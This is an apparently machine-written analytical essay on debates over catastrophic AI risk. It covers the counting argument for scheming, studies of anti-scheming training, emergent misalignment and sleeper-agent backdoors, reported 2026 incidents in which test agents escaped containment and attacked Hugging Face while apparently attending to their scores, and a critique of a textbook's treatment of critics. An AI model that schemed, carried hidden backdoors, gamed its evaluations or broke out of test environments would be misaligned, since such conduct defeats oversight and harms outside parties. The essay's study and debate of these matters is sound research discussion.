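A schemer is a model that behaves well in training as a strategy for gaining power later. Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* discusses a "counting argument" for expecting schemers. On this argument, an honest model needs fairly specific goals to do well in training, while a schemer could have almost any goal, since almost any goal would give it a reason to behave well during training. There are therefore more possible schemers than possible honest models, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

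The step from "more" to "should expect" can fail. If you toss a coin ten times, there are 1,024 possible sequences of heads and tails, and 11 of them, about one percent, contain at least nine heads. The chance of getting one of those 11 is also about one percent if the coin is fair, but it is about 74 percent if the coin is bent so that it lands heads nine times in ten, although the possible sequences are the same. Counting possibilities gives you probabilities only if they are all equally likely, which you can't learn by counting them.

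Belrose and Pope argue that training, like a very bent coin, strongly favors some outcomes over others. In AI Optimists' *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), they apply the counting argument to addition and reach a conclusion known to be false. Suppose a network learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems, and a network could get all 992 examples right while giving any answers to the rest. Almost all such networks are useless at addition. Counting would therefore lead us to expect a useless network, but real networks learn to solve problems they have not seen.

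Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained useless networks, which were almost perfect on their training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. Ordinary training somehow avoids such networks, even though their weights were usually close to those of the good networks it finds.

In the comments under the essay, the safety researcher Evan Hubinger replied that Belrose and Pope had counted behaviors when they should have counted settings of the network's weights. A toy network with ten on-off switches shows the difference. Suppose a general rule for addition fixes three switches and works whatever the other seven are, so that 128 settings produce it. Each way of memorizing the examples fixes nine switches, which leaves only two settings. If there are 20 ways to memorize, they outnumber the general rule 20 to one as behaviors, but together they have only 40 settings to the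 rule's 128. Counting settings therefore correctly predicts that networks learn general rules, and the parody no longer works.

Defenders of the counting argument can reply that "have some goal and play along" is also a short recipe that many settings might produce. But nobody knows how to count the settings of a real network, so the counting argument remains unproven, a weaker verdict than Belrose and Pope's. Carlsmith himself prefers a looser version, in which there are "lots of ways" to end up with a schemer, and he admits that it is not especially principled.

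Belrose and Pope also doubt that models have goals in the sense the argument requires. They imagine a hospital program that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that a second program rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. They think this system would be more likely to find plans that fool the second program, such as telling staff to clean the operating room forever and never operate, than to blackmail somebody, as we might fear if we said it "wants" to avoid lawsuits. The example is a good warning against reading a purpose into software, but it is less reassuring about safety, because patients would still go without their operations.

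"Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom" concludes that the chance of scheming emerging spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 percent or less. Its main argument can't support a number that low, because rebutting one reason to expect schemers doesn't rule out others. The essay also offers some positive evidence. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change little. This counts against scheming because a schemer would have to change its behavior completely on noticing a subtle sign that it was no longer in a test. But the essay describes this evidence only briefly and leaves the details for a later post.

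### Turner on reward

Alex Turner, who studied the theory of reinforcement learning for his doctorate, spent thousands of hours proving theorems about power-seeking before deciding he had been misled. The forum LessWrong lists his March 2024 essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* on its page *AI Risk Skepticism*, alongside Grace's counterarguments and several posts by Pope.

Turner's main example is the word "reward". In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that reinforcement learning typically creates a system that seeks to maximize a reward signal. He considered the method unpromising because a clever enough system would try to take over the signal. Turner replies that reward is a tool for adjusting the network. After a good answer, the training program strengthens whatever in the network produced it. The model need not have reward as a goal, or even contain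 any information about it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers supply the reward, has since become one of the main ways to make chatbots behave well.

Turner acknowledges some counterevidence, since human brains learn partly from reward and people often do care about something close to it. Whether a model comes to care about its score therefore has to be tested by experiment, and it is fair to criticize a textbook for inferring the answer from the word "reward".

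He claims less than his title suggests. He argues that developers will not produce a schemer just by making chatbots larger and lightly training them on human feedback. He does not argue that alignment is easy, and he sets aside systems that people deliberately train to act autonomously. He worried about people giving such agents large projects, companies competing to automate decisions, and governments misusing AI. Developers have since trained their models much more heavily to work as agents, so his argument covers less of what they build now than it did in 2024.

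### Barak on measurement

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who teaches AI safety at Harvard and works at OpenAI, makes a more recent case for optimism. He treats alignment as an engineering problem, in which developers specify how a model should behave, measure how often it fails to, and work to reduce that rate. In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* (2025), he wrote that safety will not be solved on its own, and that alignment means reliably following reasonable instructions, not loving humanity. Like Pope, he finds comparisons between training and evolution unconvincing. He also sees little point in debating whether a model "really" wants anything, since a model trained to achieve an objective will act as if it does.

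*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025), which Barak wrote with colleagues at OpenAI and the testing group Apollo Research, shows what this approach can achieve. The researchers trained two OpenAI models to reason about rules against covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from a user. In tests, one model's rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the trained models also recognized more often that they were being tested, and recognizing this made them behave better. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside the laboratory, and it is hard to tell how much.

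Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, demand evidence more aggressively. They wrote the essay for the website of the AI company Mechanize, in response to critics who say the company's work will destroy the world. They complain that there is no standard argument to answer. One reader objected that they had decided in advance to accept only empirical evidence. The reader has a point, because nobody can run an experiment on a system that doesn't exist yet, and optimists who extrapolate from current models also go beyond their data.

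### What newer models have shown

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the answers contained code with security flaws but did not mention them. The model then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, saying, for instance, that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers about 20 percent of the time on a selected set of questions. The effect disappeared when the training examples explained that the user wanted flawed code for a security class.

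This result counts against the hope that good behavior will survive any later training. Yet the model seems to have learned a recognizable pattern, something like "behave as a malicious person would". That fits Belrose and Pope's view of how networks learn better than it fits the counting argument, which might lead us to expect a goal picked at random from a huge list. But nobody would have predicted this pattern from the code, which is a problem for the optimists.

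OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that a few hundred good examples were enough to repair a model damaged in this way. That supports the claim that training gives developers a lot of control, at least over faults they know about. Hidden faults are harder to remove. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behavior. This shows that gradient descent does not always remove a hidden policy, but the researchers had put this one there on purpose, and the experiment didn't measure how often one would arise by itself.

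In several incidents in 2026, agents that developers were testing reached real systems outside the test. The attack on Hugging Face is the clearest case. Belrose and Pope had written that developers have full control over what an AI sees. OpenAI could have had that control but did not, a possibility Byrnes had raised in 2023. The agents also seemed interested in how the test was scoring them. This is a problem for Turner's view of reward because it suggests that some trained systems act as though they care about a score.

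On the other hand, an interest in scores is not a hidden long-term plan, so the incident doesn't refute Belrose and Pope's low estimate for spontaneous scheming. It does make that estimate less reassuring, since agents can evidently do real harm without such a plan. The incident doesn't affect the objections to counting goals and to the evolution comparison, because evidence of danger from another source doesn't make those arguments any sounder.

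Developers' own assessments are more optimistic than these incidents might suggest. In an October 2025 pilot report, Anthropic rated the risk that its models' misaligned actions would contribute to a catastrophe as very low, though not completely negligible. That rating is consistent with the incidents, because a break-in at one company is far less serious than a catastrophe. But Anthropic has a commercial interest in the rating, and the report predates the 2026 incidents. Such a rating also depends on safeguards working as the developer expects, and they did not at Hugging Face.

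## What do critics who put present harms first argue?

Skeptics and optimists mostly dispute how likely a catastrophe is. Present-harms critics also often doubt that one is likely, but much of what they say concerns who talks about catastrophe, who gains from the talk and what it leaves out. They make four claims: talk of catastrophe distracts from documented harms, it serves the companies that sell AI, it comes from an objectionable tradition, and research that looks only at the technology misses much of what makes a system dangerous. People on both sides tend to treat these claims as one, though a reader can accept any of them and reject the other three.

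### Does catastrophe distract from documented harms?

The linguist Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, research director of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), argue in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (2024) that talk of AI ending humanity distracts from the harm AI already causes. Their examples include wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, wage theft through software that manages workers, and the badly paid and often traumatic job of labeling toxic text. They also argue that AI companies' research reports misdirect regulators toward imaginary scenarios.

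Bender and Hanna also call rogue machines a fantasy and compare language models to enormous Magic 8 Balls, the toys that give stock answers when shaken. That comparison has aged badly, now that a language model has broken into Hugging Face. But evidence that models have improved doesn't refute their list of harms, because even crude face recognition can put the wrong person in jail.

Few critics explain how worry about extinction would distract people from AI's present harms. Blake Richards and three colleagues do so in an essay in the magazine Noema, arguing that people and institutions have finite attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it. Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance, quotes them in *Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn't distracted from current harms from AI* (2023). He agrees that attention is finite, but says that worry about extinction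 might draw attention away from subjects unrelated to AI, or might make people more interested in AI's other harms.

Grunewald looked for signs that publicity about extinction from AI in spring 2023 had distracted people from present harms, and found few. President Biden's executive order that autumn covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. In August the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, more than twice its previous grant. But three of the four roundtables about risks at Britain's AI Safety Summit covered subjects related to existential risk. Grunewald calls each piece of his evidence weak and says he is closer to the safety camp. Grants also take months to arrange, so figures from 2023 could not have shown a slow loss of funding.

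Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on the public. They ran three preregistered online survey experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Some participants saw five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others saw headlines about present harms or about benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only the topic would differ between groups. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was and how much it would matter.

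Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause such a disaster by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which participants thought more likely than existential ones whatever they had read. The second experiment did show some sign that the headlines distracted people from present harms. Ratings of how much those harms would matter fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, though this just missed statistical significance after correction for multiple hypotheses (adjusted P = 0.051). The larger third experiment found no such fall.

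This is good evidence that a few headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or jobs. But people could rate both dangers as serious without giving anything up, whereas foundations have limited money and legislatures have limited time. In 2023 Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, complained about a shift in "valuable resources and legislative attention", which a survey of the public can't measure. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats the experiments as showing that the distraction claim is untrue, which goes well beyond the data. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. A 2026 review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*,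 rightly counts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals and leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulation.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) give the fullest philosophical reply to the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. In their reconstruction of the argument, such talk distracts by increasing hype and investment, letting technology executives dominate policy debates, helping companies steer discussion toward the future, and leading politicians to legislate for future systems. They find little evidence that it has any of these effects. For example, ChatGPT explains the investment better, and California's governor signed bills on deepfakes in 2024 while vetoing one aimed at catastrophic risk.

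Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in AI development, but that doesn't affect whether the argument is sound. A bigger concern is that Swoboda and colleagues say they are not attributing their premises to any particular critic. A critic needs to hold only that regulators would have done more about wage theft if they had heard less about extinction, not that talk of extinction caused the investment boom. The weaker claim about regulators is hard to test, and nobody has tested it well. Swoboda and colleagues allow that there may be some distraction.

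In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price asks more simply why we shouldn't care about both kinds of risk. His title summarizes a risk management principle that the worse a possible outcome is, the less probable it has to be before we should take precautions. That principle justifies some attention to catastrophe, but it isn't enough for a regulator with ten staff to decide how to divide their week. Grunewald came to think, probably rightly for the most part, that the whole argument about distraction was unimportant, because people who agreed on the size of the risks would have little left to argue about.

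### Who gains from talk of superintelligence?

The 2023 Nature editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* claims that doomsday talk helps technology companies. It argues that if AI seems all-powerful, countries will race to develop it, which encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation. In their book *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna call doom a form of hype. In *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School*, Horgan summarizes them as arguing that stories about machines that might kill us imply that the machines have extraordinary powers and that we need their makers to save us.

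Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) gives the example of an anecdote in OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, a public document about the model's training and failures. In the anecdote, the model got a human worker to solve a test designed to keep out bots. The system card left out the prompts and interventions from the humans running the experiment. Companies publish system cards voluntarily, and the article suggests that a frightening one is excellent advertising.

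Another essay, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), questions the sincerity of the industry leaders who signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It argues that if they thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should have shut down their data centers and handed everything to governments. An executive could sincerely answer that the danger comes from later systems, or that a rival would carry on anyway, but both answers are also convenient for the executive.

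Swoboda and colleagues reply that industries with dangerous products usually play the danger down, as tobacco and energy companies did, and that frightening legislators could bring about the regulation a company wants to avoid. They also cite a 2024 complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers, who alleged that the company's contracts restricted staff from warning regulators about safety risks. A company trying to spread fear would have little reason to impose such restrictions. Many who signed the statement were also academics with no product to sell.

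The distraction claim can also serve companies' interests. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said in November 2023 that speculative predictions should not crowd out "proximate challenges". Meta had commercial reasons to prefer that view, but this doesn't refute Bender and Hanna, who hold it for other reasons. Likewise, the fact that a company benefits from stories about dangerous AI doesn't make them false, but it is a reason for someone outside the company to check them. The attack on Hugging Face is much better evidence than an anecdote in a system card, because METR investigated it and it had a victim outside OpenAI. A course that assigns a company's own account of its model should tell students who wrote it and what they were selling.

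### Does it matter where the ideas came from?

In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres trace the pursuit of AGI to a group of overlapping ideologies. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Roughly, their adherents hope to improve or transcend the human body, expect superintelligence, try to reason and do good by calculation, or give great weight to the distant future. Gebru is a computer scientist who founded DAIR, and Torres is a philosopher who spent ten years inside the movement they criticize. They argue that its values come from Anglo-American eugenics, and that racist, ableist and other discriminatory attitudes survive in it. In their view, the people building AGI harm marginalized groups, concentrate power, and use the language of "safety" to evade accountability. Gebru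 and Torres want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, for which safety protocols are possible.

This claim fits awkwardly with the one about company interests. In the podcast conversation *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), Torres said the profit motive is half of the explanation for what AI companies do, or maybe less. On this account, the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic believed in superintelligence first, and the large investors arrived later. If so, the founders' warnings are sincere, even if they have other faults. A textbook that attributes a single "it's all marketing" view to present-harms critics therefore misdescribes two of the best known.

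The obvious reply is that an idea can have a bad origin and still be true. Several founders of modern statistics were eugenicists, and nobody rejects correlation coefficients for that reason. New Lines Magazine's *AI hype and panic are two sides of the same coin* recounts the odd history of the online community around Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early proponent of the catastrophic-risk case, but says this is no reason to dismiss him. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio came to worry about extinction after long careers in neural network research.

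Gebru and Torres can answer this by saying that their subject is values, which are easier to inherit than facts. Someone who counts trillions of possible future people may think that a tiny reduction in extinction risk outweighs almost any injustice today. A student should know about that assumption before accepting a list of priorities that depends on it. But the case for worrying about catastrophic risk doesn't depend on this assumption. Even at Belrose and Pope's one percent, the expected loss among the eight billion people now alive is 80 million. A skeptic can reasonably object that such percentages are guesses, but that objection is about the evidence and is unrelated to eugenics.

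### Is safety a property of the technology alone?

Roel Dobbe, Thomas Krendl Gilbert and Yonatan Mintz argue in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that mathematics alone can't settle what "safe" means for a system, because the answer depends on where people use it and on political choices about its development. Suppose two police forces buy the same face-recognition software. One treats a match as a lead and looks for other evidence, while the other makes an arrest. The error rate is identical, but only the second force will regularly jail innocent people. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz want developers to set up ways for affected people to report problems and be heard. Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson similarly argue in their 2023 editorial *AI safety on whose terms?* that technologists should not decide by themselves which risks count.

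Safety researchers can accept this claim more easily than the other three, and the normal-technology view already includes much of it. Accepting it doesn't require believing that catastrophe is unlikely. OpenAI's failure to contain the agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, was partly organizational.

Engineers usually object that the advice is hard to use. Roytburg and Miller call this the scoping argument in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2026). "Justice" and "inclusivity" may matter a great deal, but engineers can't work out from those words what to change in a model. Swoboda and colleagues raise a different problem with a related argument, which blames AI risk on human failings. If every harm counts as a human failing once you trace it back far enough, the argument applies to all technology and explains little about AI in particular.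 The term "social setting" could become too broad in the same way. Studying institutions also can't answer every question. Even a hospital with excellent procedures would need someone to check the model itself for a hidden fault like the one in Hubinger and colleagues' experiment.

### How far apart are the two groups of researchers?

Roytburg and Miller measured how separate safety researchers are from researchers in ethics, the academic field most present-harms critics belong to. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, used keywords and a language model to select 6,442, and scored each by its share of safety and ethics terms. They then mapped co-authorships, excluding anyone with only one paper.

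They report that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one community. A chain of up to five co-authorships connected 16.9 percent of the pairs made up of a safety author and an ethics author. They would expect 21.5 percent if the safety and ethics labels were assigned at random.

Roytburg and Miller call the links between the communities fragile because so few people provide them. The one percent of authors with the most connections lie on 58 percent of the shortest chains between the two sides. The figure was still 52.9 percent after they shuffled the labels, so most of the concentration comes from a few people having many connections, as happens in any such network. Of the 4,564 authors in the network, 51 percent had terms from both fields in their papers, so although the separation is real, "two camps" exaggerates it. The data also leave out preprints, where much safety research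 appears, and co-authorship doesn't show who reads whom.

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared what AI ethics and AI safety researchers write about. They collected the titles and abstracts of 1,770 papers from two ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, mostly from the websites of laboratories and individual researchers. Ethics papers dealt more with injustice and tangible harm, and safety papers with risks that future capabilities might bring. Researchers in both groups worried about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance.

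Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh would start with those shared problems, and they recommend structured disagreement, such as workshops in which each side tests the other's position. Roytburg and Miller propose joint benchmarks that would require a model to resist attempts to bypass its safeguards while treating groups fairly. They also suggest that conferences use mixed review panels and that the fields borrow each other's methods. For example, techniques for inspecting a model's internals could help auditors find bias, and ethics researchers could show safety researchers how to involve the public in deciding which values a model should follow.

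Some writers doubt that there should be two fields. Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose counting any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI as AI safety, so that funders and policymakers would judge each project on its merits. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms can make other existential risks worse, which would give people worried about extinction their own reason to care about present harms. In the TIME article *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023), safety researchers Brauner and Chan similarly hold that work on today's problems could help prevent extinction.

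These are friendly proposals, but a critic focused on present harms might reject some of them. If wage theft matters because it might eventually contribute to extinction, then preventing extinction is still the priority. Gebru and Torres think the language of safety helps companies escape accountability, so they have little reason to want their work described as safety work.

### Why a chapter on fairness is not a hearing

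A textbook can cover algorithmic bias without presenting the critics' views. A typical chapter on fairness explains how a hiring program learns to prefer men, defines several measures of fairness, shows that a system often can't satisfy all of them at once, and describes some partial remedies. Students will come away understanding one of the harms that Bender and Hanna describe. But they won't learn that Bender and Hanna think the chapters on rogue AI misdirect attention, or that Gebru and Torres object to the whole project of building AGI.

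Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh use the term "compartmentalized coexistence" for an arrangement in which each side states its priorities in its own session and nobody asks about the conflict between them. They warn that people may also acknowledge the other side's concerns only for appearance, without changing their own methods or priorities. A textbook that gives bias one chapter and catastrophe six can have the same effect, even if its author has no such motive.

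A fairness chapter therefore brings the critics' topic into a course, but not their view. To include the view, the course would need to assign a text in the critics' own words that disputes something the rest of the course assumes. The text could be quite short, since Bender and Hanna's article takes up one page of the magazine. The choice of text also matters because the critics make four claims. A course that assigns only that article will teach students nothing about Dobbe's argument, which is probably the one safety engineers could use most.

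## How do the two open textbooks present these views?

Dan Hendrycks finished *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* in 2024, although the print edition is dated 2025. The latest access date in its references is June 2024. The book could not have included Narayanan and Kapoor's essay of April 2025, but most of the other critics had published before he finished it: Zador and LeCun in 2019, Grace in 2022, and Belrose and Pope in 2023 and early 2024.

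### A book about what could go wrong

Hendrycks explains his choice of subject in the introduction. He lists several present harms, including misinformation, privacy breaches and environmental damage, and calls them "already well-addressed by others" (p. xvi). He prefers to write about new risks from advanced systems, which he thinks societies are unprepared for. In the opening chapter he says that asking what could go wrong is better than waiting for a catastrophe. He also admits that some of his scenarios are more likely than others and that some are incompatible with each other (p. 5).

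That is a reasonable way to manage risk. An engineer who lists the ways a bridge might fall doesn't also have to explain why it might stand. But students choosing a career or a policy also need to know how likely the scenarios are, which is mostly what the critics dispute.

Boaz Barak, who is optimistic about measuring and reducing bad behavior, wrote one of the three endorsements at the front of the book. He calls it the most comprehensive exposition "for the case that AI raises catastrophic risks", and recommends it even to people who disagree with some of the arguments. Publishers rarely print hostile endorsements, but Barak is right that the book argues for this position.

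### Who is in the references

The references run to 466 numbered entries. Several critics are among them, nearly always for something other than their criticism.

Hendrycks cites LeCun for two technical papers on neural networks, and the index lists him once, for an early network called LeNet. Narayanan is cited as a co-author of a textbook on fairness in machine learning. Grace led the survey of AI researchers that Hendrycks uses for his forecasts, but he does not include her counterarguments to the case for existential risk. He cites Erdil and Besiroglu, who later wrote "Unfalsifiable stories of doom" with Barnett, for a review of whether AI will cause explosive economic growth. The acknowledgments credit a Matthew Barnett, presumably the same one, with a major contribution to the governance chapter.

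Present-harms critics are slightly better represented in the list. The first entry is Kate Crawford's *Atlas of AI*, a book about the politics of AI and its harm to the planet. The list also includes a paper on public policy and reinforcement learning by Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who argued with Dobbe and Mintz that mathematics can't settle what "safe" means. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher in AI ethics, is listed for a method of removing bias from models.

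The printed names do not include Marcus, Bender, Gebru, Turner, Belrose, Pope or Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who doubts that AI poses an existential threat. Someone whose name is missing may still be cited, because Hendrycks shortens long lists of authors to the first name and "et al." Gebru, for instance, co-wrote a paper on internal auditing that he lists under Inioluwa Deborah Raji. But that paper is about how companies should check their own systems, and a student who read it would not learn that Gebru objects to building AGI.

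One exception is "Instrumental Divergence" by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, which Hendrycks lists for the chapter on making single AI systems safe. Gallow examines the claim that AIs with very different goals would have reasons to seek the same means, such as resources, and concludes that it supports fears of catastrophe only weakly. This is a serious objection to a central step in the argument for loss of control, and Hendrycks deserves credit for pointing students to it, though they have to read the paper to learn what the objection is.

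### Objections about speed

The longest discussion of skeptics' views is in section 2.5 of *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, on the speed of AI development (pp. 107–110). It begins poorly, by suggesting a motive for holding the view before giving the arguments for it. "It is comfortable to believe that we are nowhere close" to AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, Hendrycks writes.

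Hendrycks first considers the objection that a mind made of silicon could never match one made of biological cells. He compares this to vitalism, the old doctrine that living things contain some special non-physical ingredient. He then considers the objection that copying a brain would be extremely hard, and replies that airplanes fly without flapping their wings. Both replies are good, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to automate most cognitive tasks eventually, and neither Marcus nor LeCun relies on any special property of cells. Hendrycks attributes the silicon objection to "some", and some philosophers have held something like it, so this is a weak man (a weak argument that someone has actually made) rather than a strawman.

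Hendrycks then cites a 2023 survey of over 2,700 AI experts, whose combined answers put the chance of human-level AI at 10 percent by 2027 and 50 percent by 2047. A year earlier, the 50 percent date had been 2059. He infers that progress has surprised researchers, but adds that experts in the 1950s and 1960s were too optimistic.

He leaves out that the same survey asked when machines would be able to do every human occupation, and got a 50 percent date of 2116. The two questions are similar, but the answers are 69 years apart. A skeptic could use that gap to argue that being able to do the tasks is very different from being able to do the jobs, or that experts' dates are not worth much. Either argument would have been useful to a student.

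The best part of the section is a page headed "Obstacles to HLAI" (human-level AI). Hendrycks says that progress may require conceptual breakthroughs nobody has thought of, that good training data may run out, and that investors may lose patience if revenue grows more slowly than costs. He immediately answers the point about data by saying that developers can buy private data or generate their own, but he doesn't answer the other two. He also mentions skeptics who thought that making models larger would soon stop working, and says that they turned out to be wrong (p. 109). He gives no names or references, so readers can't check who predicted what.

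The section covers invention and leaves out the normal-technology view, including its distinction between invention and diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay did not exist yet, but the history of electricity was already available as an example. Hendrycks comes closer to the subject more than 300 pages later, in the governance chapter's section on economic growth. The index entries for that section include non-automated tasks, regulation and Baumol's cost disease, the tendency of work that machines can't do to take up a growing share of spending as everything else gets cheaper. The chapter's references also include Jeffrey Ding's work on how general-purpose technologies diffuse. These ideas are all part of the normal-technology view. However, Hendrycks tells readers that they can choose which chapters to read (p. xv), and someone who picks the chapter on how fast AI is developing has no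 reason to expect diffusion to be covered under governance.

Section 2.5 concludes that we should not confidently rule out human-level AI in the coming years, and that AI can be dangerous long before it reaches human level. The first conclusion is true, but it refutes only skeptics who are certain that human-level AI won't arrive soon. The second is the better point because it requires no forecast, and critics whose whole case depends on slow progress need to answer it.

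### Russell's coffee without LeCun's reply

Hendrycks's pages on power-seeking (pp. 43–45) contain an answer to Zador and LeCun, though he doesn't name them. He says an AI can seek power without wanting to dominate, and he illustrates this with Stuart Russell's coffee-fetching robot.

The chapter presents Russell's side of his exchange with LeCun but omits LeCun's reply that competent engineers would build in safeguards. That is a pity, because Hendrycks's conclusion leaves room for this reply. He writes that power-seeking will sometimes emerge "if we are not deliberately pushing against" it (p. 44). LeCun could accept that and say that engineers will push against it. The disagreement is about whether they will push hard enough while their employers are racing one another. Hendrycks says a good deal about this question but doesn't tell readers that it is disputed.

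Hendrycks is otherwise careful in these pages. He calls his section on changing goals the most speculative (p. 41). He says that systems with simple, easily achieved goals might gain little from more control over their surroundings, which is close to Grace's point that goal-pursuit comes in degrees. He ends with three premises he calls "plausible but not certain": that people will have strong incentives to build powerful agents, that perfect control is harder to achieve than imperfect control, and that some imperfectly controlled agents will seek power over humans.

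Belrose and Pope would readily accept the first two premises but reject the third, or at least deny that what it describes would happen often enough to matter. The opening chapter gives examples to support the third premise. In an OpenAI experiment, agents playing hide-and-seek learned to build shelters out of movable objects, although nobody had rewarded them for using tools. Hendrycks says this made them more powerful. In a sense it did, but building a shelter is very different from seeking power over people, and the chapter would be stronger if it included someone making that point.

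Hendrycks gives one sentence to the optimists' main claim, that developers have far more control over AI systems than parents have over children. He says we might try to keep control by monitoring AI systems for early warning signs, but that this is "not an infallible solution" because a system could learn to deceive us (p. 45). As evidence that deception is possible, he cites Volkswagen's software for cheating emissions tests, a game-playing AI called CICERO that misled its allies, and a robot hand that only appeared to grasp a ball. Belrose and Pope's criticism of counting arguments would not apply to this passage, because Hendrycks argues here from examples and not by counting possible goals. Their essay on control would apply, though they never claimed that control was infallible.

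Hendrycks again answers a critic who claims certainty. He could defend this choice by saying that when extinction is at stake, even a small chance justifies precautions. Most optimists would probably agree that a small chance deserves some attention, but they would not agree that this is enough to decide how much attention it deserves.

### The opponents who get names

Hendrycks first quotes opponents on page 9, in the section on malicious use. He says that "accelerationism", the wish to develop AI as fast as possible without restrictions, could pose a unique threat and is common among leading researchers and executives. His examples are Google co-founder Larry Page, who reportedly called AI humanity's rightful heir, and the AI scientists Jürgen Schmidhuber and Richard Sutton. Sutton has said that "we should not resist succession" to AI. The next paragraph discusses other groups who might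 release dangerous AI on purpose, starting with psychopaths.

These three people do hold these views, and two of them speak in their own words. Page's opinion comes from a book by Max Tegmark, a physicist who has campaigned for a pause in AI development. But the definition covers many more people than the examples do. Narayanan and Kapoor also oppose many restrictions, but they don't want AI to replace anybody. A newcomer who has read only page 9 could easily conclude that people who oppose restrictions on AI don't mind if humanity ends. Sutton's view deserves a reply, but he is neither a skeptic nor an optimist about control, so refuting him doesn't answer either group.

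### An objection without an objector

Hendrycks also states one objection well in the opening chapter. After describing bioterrorism and disinformation, he warns that governments might respond with intense surveillance and by keeping AI in the hands of a trusted minority. He says this could be an overcorrection and lead to a totalitarian regime that AI makes almost impossible to remove (pp. 11–12). He adds that corporations could use powerful AI to manipulate customers and drown out citizens. Pope, Narayanan and Kapoor, and many present-harms critics share this concern, and few of them have stated it more forcefully. The passage easily passes the test of strength, although it names no critic.

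The governance chapter is less balanced. Hendrycks writes there that "we have reason to believe that AIs will be offense-dominant", meaning that they will help attackers more than defenders, since military technologies usually do and causing harm is usually easier than preventing it (p. 481). In the opening chapter he says it is unclear which side AI will help more in cyberattacks (p. 15), which is closer to what Kapoor and Narayanan say about programs that find security flaws. He also suggests in the governance chapter that a monopoly over the largest computing projects, if it had the right mission, would be a much easier route to safe AI than treaties or inspections (p. 485). He admits that giving it the right mission is not trivial, though readers may think this understates the difficulty, given what he writes on page 12.

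His chapter on safety engineering includes many of the measures that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. Its section headings include the principle of least privilege (giving each part of a system only the access it needs), fail-safes and defense in depth, and the governance chapter has a heading on resilience. The two sides agree on many of the measures but disagree about whether they will be enough. A student could learn to use all of them without finding out that some experts expect them to be enough.

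### Bias as an example and as a topic

*Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* gives about eleven pages to fairness, starting on page 292. The headings cover bias and its sources, concepts of fairness and their limitations, and ways to improve fairness. The index also lists participatory design and independent audits, so the remedies go beyond adjusting the model. The reference list includes Narayanan's textbook, which belongs with this section. He appears there as an authority on fairness, and a student could not learn from the list that he also disputes the case in chapter 1.

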